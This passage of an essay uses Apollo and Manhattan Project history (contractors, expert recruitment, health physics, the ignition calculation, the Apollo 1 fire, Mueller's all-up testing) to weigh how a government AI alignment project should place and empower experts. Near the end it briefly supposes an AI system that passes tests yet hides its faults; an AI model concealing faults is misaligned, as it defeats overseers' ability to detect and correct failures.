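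Bellcomm's engineers first studied the different ways of reaching the Moon. They also wrote specifications, worked out what Apollo needed to learn from robotic Moon probes, and evaluated possible experiments. An Apollo office report described the arrangement as unusual, because a contractor was doing the work of NASA's own engineering directorate.

General Electric had a larger and less welcome role. NASA headquarters hired it in early 1962 to check reliability, to build equipment for testing the spacecraft before launch, and to help make sure the rocket and spacecraft would fit together. The centers were glad to have the test equipment, but they did not want a contractor telling them how to put their vehicles together. "They considered us Headquarters spies," recalled Edward Miller of General Electric. Houston's Apollo manager told the company to do nothing without a work order approved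 by his office. General Electric eventually had almost a thousand people on the contract, more than half of them in Florida working on the test equipment.

Bellcomm met similar resistance. When Shea asked it to work on Apollo's flight path, John Mayer, a mission planner in Houston, told Shea that his own group had been doing that for two years. Mayer's colleagues also complained that Bellcomm's people were not always there, missed the latest changes, and sometimes gave headquarters outdated information. They had an interest in keeping outsiders away, but the complaint is plausible. Even so, Bellcomm was among the first to push for landing at a precise spot on the Moon, which astronauts did after the first landing.

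Apollo's leaders deliberately brought in General Electric to check the work of NASA's own engineers, and the people whose work would be checked resisted. The NASA centers could not keep the company out, but they could restrict it to jobs they found useful. An alignment expert sent to examine other people's models might have the same trouble, and spending some time with the team first would help.

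### What NASA had and what it could buy

When Apollo began, NASA had people who could design, test and fly a small spacecraft, and others who could develop a large rocket. It lacked experience in managing a program as big as Apollo, enough systems engineers to coordinate it, and the factories to build the hardware. It bought or borrowed all of these afterward. The managers from missile programs knew little about keeping people alive in space, but Gilruth's staff had that knowledge, so NASA did not need people who knew both that and how to manage a large program.

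The existing staff also made contracting possible, because NASA's engineers wrote the specifications, judged the bids and supervised the work. Levine argues that they could do this because they still built some things themselves, and that otherwise they could not have kept contractors at arm's length. In Houston they made prototypes of capsules and other equipment in their own workshops, so they often knew as much as the people they supervised. In a 1962 report to Kennedy, which Webb helped to prepare, the budget director, David Bell, warned that contracting had harmed the government's own ability to do research. He advised agencies to keep good laboratories so that they would be better-informed buyers.

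This half of Apollo supports the weak conclusion, but it is much less clear that the existing staff was indispensable. In 1954 the Air Force lacked engineers as good as the Army's for its long-range missiles and had no time to recruit them, so it hired a private company, Ramo-Wooldridge, to give technical direction to the other contractors. The missiles worked. Space Technology Laboratories, which later supplied Shea and Mueller, grew out of that company. NASA might have managed Apollo in a similar way, but it would have depended on one contractor to judge whether the others were right.

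The outsiders are evidence against the time premise, because they filled some of the most senior positions and did most of the engineering, and many started within a year. But NASA was buying skills that already existed on a large scale, because the government had spent much of the 1950s paying companies to build missiles. There are far fewer alignment experts. If a government AI project needed hundreds of them, it could not simply contract with a company to supply them, as NASA did with AT&T.

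The insiders who mattered most to Apollo were in working teams with their own laboratories and projects, rather than waiting individually in policy jobs. The closest equivalent for AI would be a government group that trains and tests models itself and has enough practical experience to tell whether a company's claims about alignment are true. Creating such a group before a project begins would be a form of early placement, but Congress or an agency would have to pay for a laboratory, and alignment experts cannot make that happen just by applying for government jobs.

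## Where the experts came from and what freed them to move

Most of the engineers Apollo needed worked for companies, but this hardly mattered because there were so many of them. When arguing about early placement, people often confuse whether enough experts with the needed skill exist, wherever they work, with whether the government already employs them on the day the project launches.

The wartime programs depended on scientists from outside government. Of the 29 people Hawkins and colleagues name in the initial scientific staff of Los Alamos, only two came from government laboratories: Seth Neddermeyer from the National Bureau of Standards and David Inglis from the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory. The economists Gross and Sampat (2022) report in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that the OSRD, the agency that ran civilian war research, had 850 full-time paid employees at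 its peak, while tens of thousands of scientists around the country worked on its research.

### How many physicists there were

In mid-1941 TIME reported that some 1,500 American physicists, one in four, were working on defense. Henry Barton, the director of the American Institute of Physics, estimated that defense research was taking on another 100 recruits a month. TIME's figures imply that the country had about 6,000 physicists, so the thirty or so who got the first radar echoes at MIT were about half of one percent of the total.

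Recruiters took the best people first. Gross and Sampat report that by October 1941, OSRD research had involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists, as measured by the directory *American Men of Science*. At Barton's rate, only about a third of all physicists would have been in defense work by then. Some of the top people may have been involved only part-time, but anyone who started recruiting in 1942 had few leading physicists left.

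Nuclear physicists were a much smaller group, and their field was young. Lawrence built his first cyclotrons in the early 1930s, and James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932. That year Edwin McMillan, who had trained on molecular beams at Princeton, went to Berkeley on a National Research Council fellowship. According to the American Institute of Physics, he spent the rest of the decade there working on cyclotrons, nuclear physics and radiochemistry. By 1940 he had most of the skills he would need for the radar and bomb projects, though nobody had been preparing him for war work.

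Persecution in Europe also drove scientists to the United States. Germany began dismissing Jewish academics in 1933, and Italy followed in 1938. Of the 29 people on the Los Alamos list, at least five had left Europe because of persecution: Hans Bethe, Felix Bloch, Emilio Segrè, Edward Teller and Victor Weisskopf. Enrico Fermi, at Chicago, had left Italy because his wife was Jewish. NIST's *World War II Research* describes the recently arrived scientists as a small band who were certain of war while most Americans still hoped for peace.

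Fellowships, university posts and immigration had therefore done more to prepare the country for these projects than any decision about government jobs. The same may be true of alignment. Moving an expert from a laboratory to an agency doesn't increase the number of experts, and it may slow the growth in that number if she stops teaching and supervising.

### How a contract released a scientist

The NDRC began in the summer of 1940 by surveying universities about their facilities, staff and current research. Officials relied on the resulting list throughout the war and called it "the Bible". After Pearl Harbor they made a similar survey of industry.

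When one of the NDRC's sections wanted research done, it wrote a short proposal that named possible contractors. It preferred institutions that needed the fewest new people and the least new equipment. The committee voted at a weekly meeting, and Bush made the final decision. The contractor nearly always started under a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. The contract usually ran for about six months, on the understanding that the NDRC would extend it if the work went well. It described the problem in general terms and called for a final report, but the scientists chose the method.

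Physicists stayed on their universities' payrolls, so they did not have to apply for federal jobs or resign from their own. TIME reported in 1941 that employers contributed the salaries and laboratories, while the NDRC paid for extra assistants and equipment. Gross and Sampat, who have compiled data on all the OSRD's contracts, describe a more generous system. The government reimbursed research costs and also paid for overhead, which was new at the time, at a rate of 50 percent for universities and 100 percent for firms.

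Companies were harder to satisfy because the first contracts let the government decide who would own any invention. Several firms refused to sign. They objected that they were lending their best people at cost, often for work close to their own products, and might be barred from using the results. After long negotiations, the NDRC gave most firms the first right to patent what they invented and kept a free license for national defense. It kept the original, stricter terms for projects in which the government supplied much of the equipment and staff, such as the radar laboratory.

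If a physicist could work at his own university, a contract with the university was enough. To work at a central laboratory, he had to move, and his employer usually gave him leave. Hawkins and colleagues note that many of the first scientists at Los Alamos had already taken leave from one university to work at another institution. Los Alamos was therefore their second wartime move, but because they were on leave, they still had a job to go back to.

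### Pay and the end of ordinary research

Los Alamos paid some scientists a salary based on their degrees and the years since they had earned them, and paid others at their previous rate, on a principle of "no loss no gain". Academics normally earned their salaries over ten months, so the laboratory paid them twelve-tenths of that salary for a full year. A professor on $4,000 would have received $4,800. The system was simple, but people from industry earned more than academics for similar work, and skilled technicians, whom the laboratory had to hire at market rates, often earned more than young scientists.

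The Manhattan District's personnel history describes looser rules elsewhere in the bomb project. Scientists working for the project's research contractors, mostly universities, probably got the largest raises of any project employees. The raises made up for the lost advantages of academic life and brought their pay closer to that of colleagues in industry. Many asked for more than the Army thought justified, and the Army paid because the project could not succeed without them.

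By 1941 many physicists also had less reason to stay in their ordinary research. James Conant came back from Britain that spring and reported that "all research in physics, except on war problems, has ceased". General Electric announced that it had stopped its normal research on commercial radio and television. A physicist who put his experiments aside did not fall far behind his rivals, because they were doing the same. An AI researcher who joined a government project while everyone else kept publishing or earning company salaries would give up more.

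Scientists stopped ordinary research to do war work, and Bush thought of that work as a long-run waste of scientific effort, however vital it was. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, treat this disruption of ordinary research as one of the main tradeoffs a government faces when it mobilizes science in a crisis.

### The draft, and one recruit's way around it

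Arthur Compton thought a hundred trained physicists might be worth more than a million infantrymen, and according to TIME the military authorities agreed. But local draft boards decided whom to call up, and they had no way of knowing what a physicist was working on.

In *Oral-History:Louis F. Moose* (Aspray, 1991), Moose, an electrical engineer, recalls graduating from Berkeley in 1940 and staying on as a part-time teaching assistant. He had a low draft number, and the Navy had rejected him for officer training because he wore glasses. His draft board told him it would not exempt him for a second year of teaching, but it found him a job designing electrical conduits for a battleship at the Puget Sound navy yard.

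Meanwhile Lauriston Marshall, his main professor, had gone to the Radiation Laboratory and arranged a place for him there. Moose had never heard of radar, but it sounded more interesting than conduits. When he went back to tell the board, he had to ask whether its members were cleared to hear about classified work, and they were not. He started at MIT in May 1941.

Moose had specialized in power distribution, and he thought very few people anywhere were well prepared for his work. Colleagues taught him about magnetrons, and by the end of the war he had six or eight people working with him on magnetrons for three-centimeter radar. He also remembered a biologist who "did a marvelous job as a physicist". So more people could fill junior jobs than a count of physicists would suggest, as long as there were experienced people to teach them.

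A job at the navy yard would have made Moose a government worker at about the same time, but he would have been no use to radar work there.

As the war went on, deferments took more organization. The OSRD set up an office to handle them for its staff and contractors. At Los Alamos the average scientific or technical worker was under thirty, so most of the men were liable for the draft. Secrecy prevented the laboratory from telling draft boards why it needed them. The Manhattan District screened its contractors' requests and sent doubtful ones to panels of Army officers. It then asked state draft directors to take its word for the rest, and they usually did.

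In February 1944 the War Department stopped allowing deferments for men under 22 who worked for it or its contractors. Los Alamos had a small group of highly trained men under that age, whom the Army drafted and assigned straight back to the laboratory as soldiers. By the time of Hiroshima the Manhattan District had individually picked more than 3,600 scientific and technical men for military posts in the project.

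The military draft also threatened the future supply of experts. TIME's *Technical Deferment* describes how Edward Elliott, the president of Purdue University and a wartime manpower official, got an engineering committee to call for the immediate, temporary deferment of engineering students. The engineers wanted a national plan for using the limited supply of new graduates, instead of advice to thousands of local draft boards.

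### What the National Roster was for

In 1940 the National Resources Planning Board, a federal agency, planned a National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel to find out where experts were. Science News' *Great Roster of Scientists and Experts Now in Making* (1940) announced it that August. The Roster sent out questionnaires and put the answers on punch cards. A wartime chart posted online as *The National Roster* (2021) gives the Roster's purpose as supplying the government with facts about the staff and equipment of universities, industry and government.

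The Roster seems to have played little part in recruiting the first radar scientists, because it was still being built after they started. In a letter of January 16, 1941, which the auction house Swann Galleries has offered, Roosevelt thanked the Roster's director, Leonard Carmichael, for describing how he was building the index. By then the Radiation Laboratory's core staff had been at work for two months. Lawrence had found them among people he knew, and the NDRC's members had also recruited mostly from their own networks. To find laboratories that could take on a problem, the NDRC consulted its own survey rather than the Roster.

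The Roster was more useful for junior staff. M. H. Trytten, an official from the Roster, visited campuses for Los Alamos part-time for several months. The Manhattan District also credited the Roster with helping it find technically trained soldiers.

Someone did need to know whom to call, which partly supports the idea that a project will need insiders. But Lawrence and Oppenheimer knew because they had spent years in the field, and a central list was a poor substitute for that experience in recruiting senior scientists.

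### When one program's gain was another's loss

By 1943 recruiters were mostly moving scientists from one war project to another. McMillan went from radar at MIT to underwater sound in San Diego and then to Los Alamos. Robert Bacher and Bethe also came to Los Alamos from the radar laboratory. According to Hawkins and colleagues, others would gladly have come but had commitments they could not break.

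The harm to the radar laboratory is harder to judge. Moose recalled that it was always short of trained people and that he could have found work for two or three more, but added that the same is true anywhere in industry. The laboratory kept growing after Bacher and Bethe left, so losing them can't have damaged it severely.

The OSRD's budget rose from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $142.5 million in 1942–43, but the number of experienced physicists could not grow 23-fold to match. Gross and Sampat conclude that the agency had to ration people more than funds. It ranked its projects so that radar, the bomb and penicillin got the best scientists first, and Conant could press a laboratory to release someone. A crash program that recruits from a small field needs an official with this kind of power if other government projects want the same people.

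Nearly everyone on Oppenheimer's list in late 1942 was already working for the government, directly or through a contract, which made them harder to recruit.

### When this way of mobilizing science works

Gross and Sampat think the OSRD's methods are most relevant to acute crises. In its medical research, the experts did much better when the basic discovery already existed, which suggests a further condition for using those methods.

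The OSRD's medical committee supported two penicillin programs at once. One tried to grow more of the natural drug from mold. Scientists already knew that the drug worked, but they couldn't produce enough of it. In 1942 American firms made about 40 million units a month, enough for some 40 patients. By June 1945 they made nearly 650 billion a month, enough for about 650,000. In the other program, nine firms, two universities and a federal department tried to work out the structure of the molecule and synthesize it. Some of its scientists promised results in months. They did not succeed during the war, but their work helped later researchers develop new penicillins.

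The malaria program was similar. Researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals, but the drug that protected the troops was atabrine, which had been on sale before the war. Chloroquine, a better drug that came out of the research, arrived too late. Conant wrote afterward that the time for basic research is before a crisis, and that in the war "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account".

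The atomic bomb is a partial exception, since the OSRD paid for fundamental research on fission when nobody knew whether a weapon was possible. But physicists had worked out much of the theory before the all-out effort began.

Gross and Sampat also list ways the 1940s were unusual. The OSRD was a new agency with little red tape and an almost unlimited budget, and its director could go straight to the president. The country was drafting more than ten million men, so nearly every scientist had friends or relatives at the front. During the Covid pandemic, by contrast, politics was more divided, and the National Institutes of Health could not shift quickly to new problems. Gross and Sampat warn that much of what we know about the OSRD comes from people who helped run it and had policies to promote.

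### A hundred experts on launch day

Suppose a government AI project launches tomorrow, and exactly a hundred people in the country can do the alignment work it needs. Either all of them already have government posts, or they all work for universities, companies and nonprofits.

In both versions, the project can probably get thirty such people, but it will fall short if it needs 150. It can send letters of intent to the outsiders' employers and have the outsiders start work where they are. Some will refuse, and at Oppenheimer's success rate the project would get about 45 of the hundred.

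The insiders may already have clearances, and some will know the officials in charge. But they will be scattered among agencies that have their own uses for them. NASA waited more than a year for the Army to give up Wernher von Braun's division. A president could speed up such transfers, but he could also press universities and companies to release their people, as Conant did.

Where the experts work matters more if the project needs eighty of them. Forty-five volunteers would not be enough, and the government might do better with people it could reassign, though civil servants can resign. Where they work also matters before the launch, because officials deciding whether to start a project, and what kind, are more likely to ask colleagues who work nearby. They can also consult outsiders, as Bush did with Compton and Lawrence, but only if someone thinks to ask them.

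The comparison assumes a hundred experts in both versions, which favors early placement. If the insiders took their posts five years ago, most have probably done less research since and trained fewer people. Suppose half of the outsiders each trained one newcomer in those five years, as Moose's colleagues trained him, and the insiders trained nobody. Then the project could choose from 150 experts outside government or 100 inside it. The gap would shrink if the government posts were in working laboratories that took on students and junior staff.

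## When the programs brought in safety specialists

Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Webb mostly recruited people to make the technology work. Many alignment experts are more like safety specialists, so fast recruiting alone does not refute the selection premise. The premise looks weak if the leaders of the Manhattan Project and Apollo sought out safety specialists early, and fairly strong if they did so only after people had died.

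### The health group at Chicago

The Chicago laboratory had safety specialists before it had a reactor. Arthur Compton later recalled that his physicists had begun to worry about their life expectancy. They knew many early radioactivity researchers had not lived long, and they expected to handle far more radioactive material. In the summer of 1942, about eight months after the project's launch, Compton set up a Health Division and brought in Robert Stone to run it.

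Stone was an outsider with the right experience. He chaired the radiology department at the University of California's medical school in San Francisco. He had also treated cancer patients with neutrons from the Berkeley cyclotron, which shrank tumors but gave some patients painful side effects, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. DOE's *Human Radiation Experiments* records that he had asked for studies of what fission products did in the bodies of small animals, so that doctors would know how to protect people.

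Ernest Wollan, a cosmic-ray physicist, led the section of Stone's division that protected the staff. ORAU's *Ernest Wollan's Film Badge from Manhattan Project (ca.1943)* describes its members as the first people to work full-time on radiation safety. They called themselves health physicists, partly because most were physicists and partly, as Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Health Physics & Nuclear Medicine During the Manhattan Project* explains, because of the project's secrecy. The pocket instruments of the time were unreliable, so in September 1942 Wollan and a colleague, Norm Goldstein, began working out how to measure a person's exposure with photographic film. Herbert Parker, a medical physicist from Seattle, also came to Chicago that year. A new profession grew out of this group, and *The Origins of the Health Physics Society* (Kathren and Tarr, 1974) traces its American society to the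 Manhattan District.

The division could draw on existing radiation limits. In the 1910s and 1920s, women who painted watch dials with radium had licked their brushes to a point, and some died of bone disease or cancer. Relying mainly on their cases, an American committee set a limit in 1941 of 0.1 microgram of radium in a worker's body. The limit for X-rays and gamma rays, 0.1 roentgen a day, dated from 1934. Nobody had experience of plutonium, so project doctors scaled up the radium limit to five micrograms. They cut this to one in 1945, after animal experiments showed that plutonium damaged bone more than they had assumed.

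In 1943 the Army chose its own medical chief, Stafford Warren, a radiologist from Rochester, New York, who had worked extensively for the Eastman company. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says his relations with Stone's division soon became strained because Warren put military needs first. Warren became General Groves's personal doctor and one of the few people Groves confided in. This suggests a subtler version of the selection premise, in which a leader hires safety specialists but listens most to those who share his priorities.

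Safety specialists can also adopt a project's priorities in ways that harm others. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the project injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients to learn how fast the body excretes it. They wanted the information to protect workers, but almost none of the patients had given informed consent.

Even so, the Health Division is strong evidence against the simple version of the premise. Compton found his specialists within months, before anyone at Chicago had been seriously hurt and before Groves took over. But the scientists he most needed were asking for protection from a danger to themselves. The division was also responsible only for exposure and accidents. Other Chicago scientists later objected to the harm the bomb would do if it worked as intended, though they had not been hired to assess that harm.

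### Who checked whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere

The project's most extreme safety question was whether a bomb could set fire to the air. If the explosion made the air hot enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release enough heat to cause more fusion, spreading the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Edward Teller raised the possibility in the summer of 1942, when Oppenheimer's theorists met at Berkeley, and Oppenheimer took it seriously enough to consult Compton. Hans Bethe soon concluded that it was extremely unlikely.

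Teller and another theorist, Emil Konopinski, apparently wrote a first report in 1943. They wrote a fuller one with Cloyd Marvin in August 1946, thirteen months after the first bomb test. It compares how fast colliding nitrogen nuclei produce energy, which increases with temperature, with how fast energy is lost as radiation. The nuclei pass energy to electrons, which radiate it, and air is so transparent that the radiation escapes without heating the gas nearby. The reaction can therefore spread only if, at some temperature, fusion produces energy faster than the electrons radiate it away. The safety factor is the ratio of losses to gains, and it has to stay above one.

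Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react, and that each reaction would release 17.7 million electron volts, a high figure. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The safety factor fell as the air got hotter, to roughly two at around a hundred billion degrees. But heating enough air to that temperature, a ball about 57 meters in radius, would have required the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material. The bomb tested in New Mexico in July 1945 contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

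The argument was less certain than these numbers make it seem. The three physicists admitted that it was complex and lacked a good experimental basis, and they recommended further work. In October 1945 Teller told Enrico Fermi that the risk had probably been greater at the first test, because the theorists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. Bethe was more confident, and according to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he said in 1991 that physicists had known before the test that ignition was impossible. James Conant, who watched the test, was surprised by how long the flash lasted and briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited.

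The theorists who checked the danger were also designing the bomb. This counts against the selection premise, since the leaders' own recruits thought of the possible catastrophe before Los Alamos existed, without needing a safety specialist to point it out. But nobody independent reviewed their answer. In March 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who admitted that he knew little about nuclear physics, wrote to Bethe to ask whether an underwater test might ignite the sea. He thought the arguments for running even a slight risk of such a disaster looked very weak to an outsider. His letter reached Groves, but it is not clear that it changed anything.

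The theorists were right. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory ruled out a self-spreading explosion in either the air or the oceans. Teller and Bethe could settle the question by calculation because they understood most of the physics. But nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for a very capable AI system, so its builders' confidence would be weaker evidence that it is safe.

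### Two deaths at Los Alamos

The physicists were less careful about the more ordinary danger of a laboratory accident. To find out how close a piece of plutonium was to sustaining a chain reaction, experimenters at Los Alamos surrounded it by hand with material that reflected neutrons back into it. On the evening of August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was working alone when he dropped a tungsten carbide brick onto the stack he was building around a plutonium core. The core briefly went critical, meaning it sustained a chain reaction, and he died of radiation sickness 25 days later.

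The laboratory then required at least two people for such experiments, two instruments that gave an audible warning, and a written plan. It also began to consider remote control. Nine months later, on May 21, 1946, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same core. He had left out the spacers that were meant to keep the two halves of a beryllium shell apart, and was holding up the top half with a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped, and Slotin died nine days later. The seven other people in the room survived. After that, the laboratory banned assembly by hand, and operators eventually worked from about a quarter of a mile away.

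Los Alamos had employed a health group since 1943, so these deaths do not show that its leaders refused to hire safety specialists. But the physicists still decided for themselves how to run a dangerous experiment, and Slotin's expertise in it made him bolder. The laboratory introduced rules after the first death, but he could still partly ignore them. After he died, it installed equipment that let people run the experiment from outside the room.

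### Apollo's safety staff before 1967

NASA had safety staff before Kennedy's speech launched Apollo in May 1961. A record of appointments on American Spacecraft, a site that reproduces NASA histories, shows that Robert Gilruth's Space Task Group had a Reliability and Flight Safety Office by April 1961. Frederick Bailey ran it and reported to Gilruth's office.

*Apollo Experience Report* (Rice, 1975), a NASA account of safety work at the Houston center, describes how the center's small Flight Safety Office lost touch with the engineers as Apollo grew. The office advised the program offices but could not give them orders. This worked well for Mercury and Gemini because the engineers knew one another and understood the whole project. Then Apollo began building hardware, thousands of people joined, managers kept reorganizing, and failed tests took up more and more time. The safety office did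 not grow enough to follow what the engineers were doing.

NASA already cared about crew safety, and Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, the agency's own history of the spacecraft, suggests that some aspects of it received extreme attention. NASA had also paid for research on fire in the pure oxygen that its astronauts breathed. In 1964 Emmanuel Roth, a medical researcher, warned the agency that most fabrics, including some supposedly flameproof ones, would burn violently in it. The same year Frank Hendel, a scientist at North American Aviation, the spacecraft's builder, published a warning that the danger was especially great on the launch pad. American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, a chapter from NASA's history of its launch center, also lists several oxygen fires at other organizations between 1964 and 1966.

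### The fire and the inquiry

On January 27, 1967, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in their spacecraft at Cape Kennedy. The rocket below them had no fuel. The cabin held pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above normal air pressure and more than three times the pressure planned for space. A fire started, probably from an electrical arc near the floor. The hatch opened inward, so the rising pressure held it shut, and even in normal conditions the crew needed at least 90 seconds to open it. All three men died of asphyxia. Rescuers took about five minutes to open the hatches.

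Webb appointed the Apollo 204 Review Board to investigate the fire on Apollo 204, now called Apollo 1. Six of its eight members worked for NASA, and the others came from the Air Force and the Bureau of Mines. In its *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, the board concluded that the organizations responsible for the test's safety "failed to identify it as being hazardous". NASA reserved that label for tests with dangers such as fuel, live explosives or high-pressure tanks, so no fire, rescue or medical teams were standing by.

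NASA had reviewers, but the test still escaped notice. A chart prepared for the Apollo 204 Review Board shows that North American's safety staff checked each test procedure for hazards. Safety staff at the launch center and the Air Force's test range then had to approve any hazardous operation. But they all checked for dangers they already recognized. Responsibility was also divided awkwardly. The management appendix to the board's report shows that the Apollo office in Houston set the requirements for crew safety and reliability while also controlling costs and schedules (Apollo 204 Review Board).

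Past success seems to be the best explanation for the mistake. Mercury and Gemini had used pure oxygen without a serious fire. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) could find only overconfidence to explain why hundreds of highly trained people, including the astronauts, had missed the danger. Robert Seamans, NASA's deputy administrator, admitted to Congress that earlier experience had made the agency less alert to fire. Time's *Locking the Fire Doors* adds that NASA had tested the flammability of cabin materials at 5 pounds per square inch, but not at the higher pressure used on the launch pad.

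Thomas Baron, a quality inspector for North American, looked for faults almost obsessively. He filed so many complaints that his department ran out of forms, and colleagues called him "Discrepancy Report" Baron. NASA officials interviewed him in December 1966 and asked the company to look into his charges, which included poor workmanship and faulty installation. North American dismissed him in early January, about three weeks before the fire. His former chief agreed that most of the faults were real, but NASA's historians say that none was serious enough to cause a disaster. Managers may find such an inspector exhausting, but they still need someone to do his job. To do it better than Baron did, a safety specialist would have had to identify the danger that led to the fire.

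### Lederer and the outside panel

After the fire, NASA quickly found the expert it wanted, Jerome Lederer. He had worked on aviation safety since the 1920s and had inspected Charles Lindbergh's airplane the day before it crossed the Atlantic. He directed the government's Bureau of Aviation Safety during the war, and from 1948 he led the Flight Safety Foundation, through which airlines and manufacturers shared information about accidents. In 1967, the year he retired from the foundation, NASA asked him to set up and run a safety office for human spaceflight, according to the foundation's *Jerome F. Lederer*. He later directed safety for the whole agency.

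Lederer's case supports the historical objection because NASA recruited him within a year of wanting him, even though he had spent two decades outside government. It also supports the selection premise, since NASA did not give him this job until six years after Kennedy's speech and after three deaths.

The reforms gave safety staff more power. In Houston, most of them moved into a single office that reported to the center's director, and experienced engineers joined from a contractor in late 1967. For each mission, the safety staff listed the hazards and tracked each one until engineers had removed it or both the safety office and the Apollo office had accepted the risk. Before the first Apollo spacewalk, they examined ten potentially fatal events, such as a collision that could tear the astronaut's suit. Rice thinks a safety program needs enough qualified engineers, freedom to make independent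 assessments and full support from the top. Before the fire, the office had fallen short on at least the number of qualified engineers.

Other additions were of more doubtful value. NASA paid Boeing $73 million in one year to help coordinate and check the program, even though Boeing was also building part of the Saturn V rocket. Boeing sent 771 people to the launch center alone, and many NASA employees there considered the contract a public relations exercise. But the Boeing staff found some problems, including wrongly marked pipes that might have caused a disaster.

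Congress wanted advice from people outside the program, so it created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in August 1967. NASA's *Background* quotes the panel's legal duties: to review the safety studies and plans "that are referred to it", and to advise the administrator on hazards and safety standards. The administrator appointed its members and could ignore their advice. The panel did not prevent the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* and its crew of seven in 2003. SpaceNews reported that all eleven of the panel's members and consultants resigned after the inquiry into that accident to let NASA and Congress redesign it. The panel still exists, and NASA announced a public meeting for August 2026.

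NASA was able to learn from the fire and recover from it. Its engineers could take the burned spacecraft apart, find out roughly what had gone wrong and build a better one. They gave the new spacecraft a hatch that opened in seconds, removed much of the flammable material and changed the air used on the pad. By May 1967 the estimated cost of Apollo had risen by $472 million, about 2 percent. The first crewed Apollo flight took place in October 1968, twenty months late, and astronauts landed on the Moon the following July.

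### How far the comparison fits alignment

Chicago got its health group early because the scientists recognized a danger to themselves and asked for help. Los Alamos and NASA also had safety staff, but gave them enough authority only after people had died. The record therefore gives fair support to the claim that leaders will hire too few safety specialists and give them too little power while everything seems to be going well. It does not support the stronger claim that leaders will refuse to hire them.

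The comparison may be too pessimistic about alignment. A model needs some alignment work to be usable at all, so a project leader has an incentive to hire people who can do it, whereas a radiation badge did not help a bomb explode. Apollo is a closer parallel than the bomb, because a spacecraft that killed its crew had failed. The Review Board treated reliability as necessary for both safety and success.

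But Apollo also shows the limits of that incentive. NASA's leaders had every reason to prevent a fire, yet they missed the danger because pure oxygen had worked on every previous flight. Any competent project will work on faults that annoy users every day. But an AI system that behaved well in thousands of tests but would fail in an untested situation would give its makers the same false confidence, and a system that hid its faults would make the problem worse. The leader might then employ many alignment experts to make the system follow instructions and very few to look for failures nobody had yet seen.

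Early placement might not fix this. NASA already had a safety office when Kennedy spoke, and the office still fell behind. It would have helped more to require that the safety staff grow with the program, see every test plan and report to someone who wasn't responsible for the schedule. Officials could write such a rule for an AI project in advance. The rule would matter most if the first serious failure could be the kind of catastrophe Daniel Kokotajlo fears, because the project might then have no chance to hire someone like Lederer afterward.

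## Whether scientists who joined late could change decisions

The influence premise is that experts who join a program late cannot change its main decisions. We can test this against cases from Apollo and the bomb project. The results depend a good deal on whether the decision was about how to build the technology or what to do with it.

### Mueller and the first Saturn V flight

George Mueller came to NASA from industry in September 1963, 27 months after Kennedy's speech, to run human spaceflight. He asked two experienced staff members to study the chances of landing on the Moon by 1970, and they estimated one in ten.

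One problem was the plan for testing the Saturn V. Wernher von Braun's engineers were used to testing new rockets one stage at a time. On the first flight, only the bottom stage would fire, with two dummy stages on top. The second flight would add a live second stage, and astronauts would first fly on the seventh. Mueller (1963), in *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, a memo dated October 31, told NASA's centers to put three live stages and a complete spacecraft on the first flight, an approach engineers call all-up testing. He wanted astronauts on the third flight.

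Von Braun's senior staff reacted with "shock and incredulity", one of them recalls in Bilstein (1980), *Stages to Saturn*, a NASA history of the rocket. Another could not remember anyone who thought the idea would work. The team had fired dozens of test rounds before the V-2, their wartime missile, was ready for use, and they remembered many failures with later rockets. They also worried about the second stage, which had five engines burning liquid hydrogen.

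Mueller gave the centers less than two weeks to reply. On November 8 von Braun wrote that he saw no fundamental reason against the plan but wanted a fallback. He also told Mueller by telephone that his team was solidly behind it, which was a considerable exaggeration. A month later Arthur Rudolph, who managed the Saturn V, showed Mueller a model of the rocket beside a much smaller one of Minuteman, an Air Force missile that used all-up testing. Mueller replied "So what?" when Rudolph explained how much more complicated the Saturn was.

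The engineers also went to Robert Seamans, then NASA's general manager. Mueller recalls in Air & Space's *A&S Interview* that Seamans heard them out and then told them they had better talk to Mueller.

Mueller was in a strong position. James Webb, the head of NASA, had approved the new plans on October 28, and a reorganization days later made the center directors report to Mueller. Congress was pressing for a smaller budget, and the old plan needed more flights and more time. Mueller also knew all-up testing from Air Force missiles. Even so, Ernst Stuhlinger, one of von Braun's colleagues, recalled that Mueller had won them over with a psychological rather than a technical argument (quoted in Mueller's obituary, Los Angeles Times, 2015).

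The first Saturn V flew successfully on November 9, 1967, and the third carried the crew of Apollo 8 around the Moon. Mueller could not undo everything NASA had decided before he came. It had already ordered rockets and launch pads for the old plan and ended up with more than it needed. But he changed one of the program's most important technical decisions within two months of arriving, so the influence premise does not hold as a general rule.

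### Houbolt and the route to the Moon

John Houbolt, by contrast, had worked for NASA and its predecessor in Virginia since the early 1940s. He still needed a long campaign to get NASA to consider lunar orbit rendezvous, the method that took astronauts to the Moon.

When Kennedy spoke, most of NASA's planners favored direct ascent, in which an enormous new rocket, the Nova, would launch a spacecraft that landed whole on the Moon and then flew home. Another method was to send up several smaller rockets and assemble the spacecraft in Earth orbit. A third, lunar orbit rendezvous, would keep the main spacecraft in orbit around the Moon while a small lander carried astronauts down and back. The fuel for the journey home and the heavy heat shield would not have to land and take off again. In early 1960 William Michael, an engineer at the same center as Houbolt, calculated that this method could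 cut the weight of the mission by half or more.

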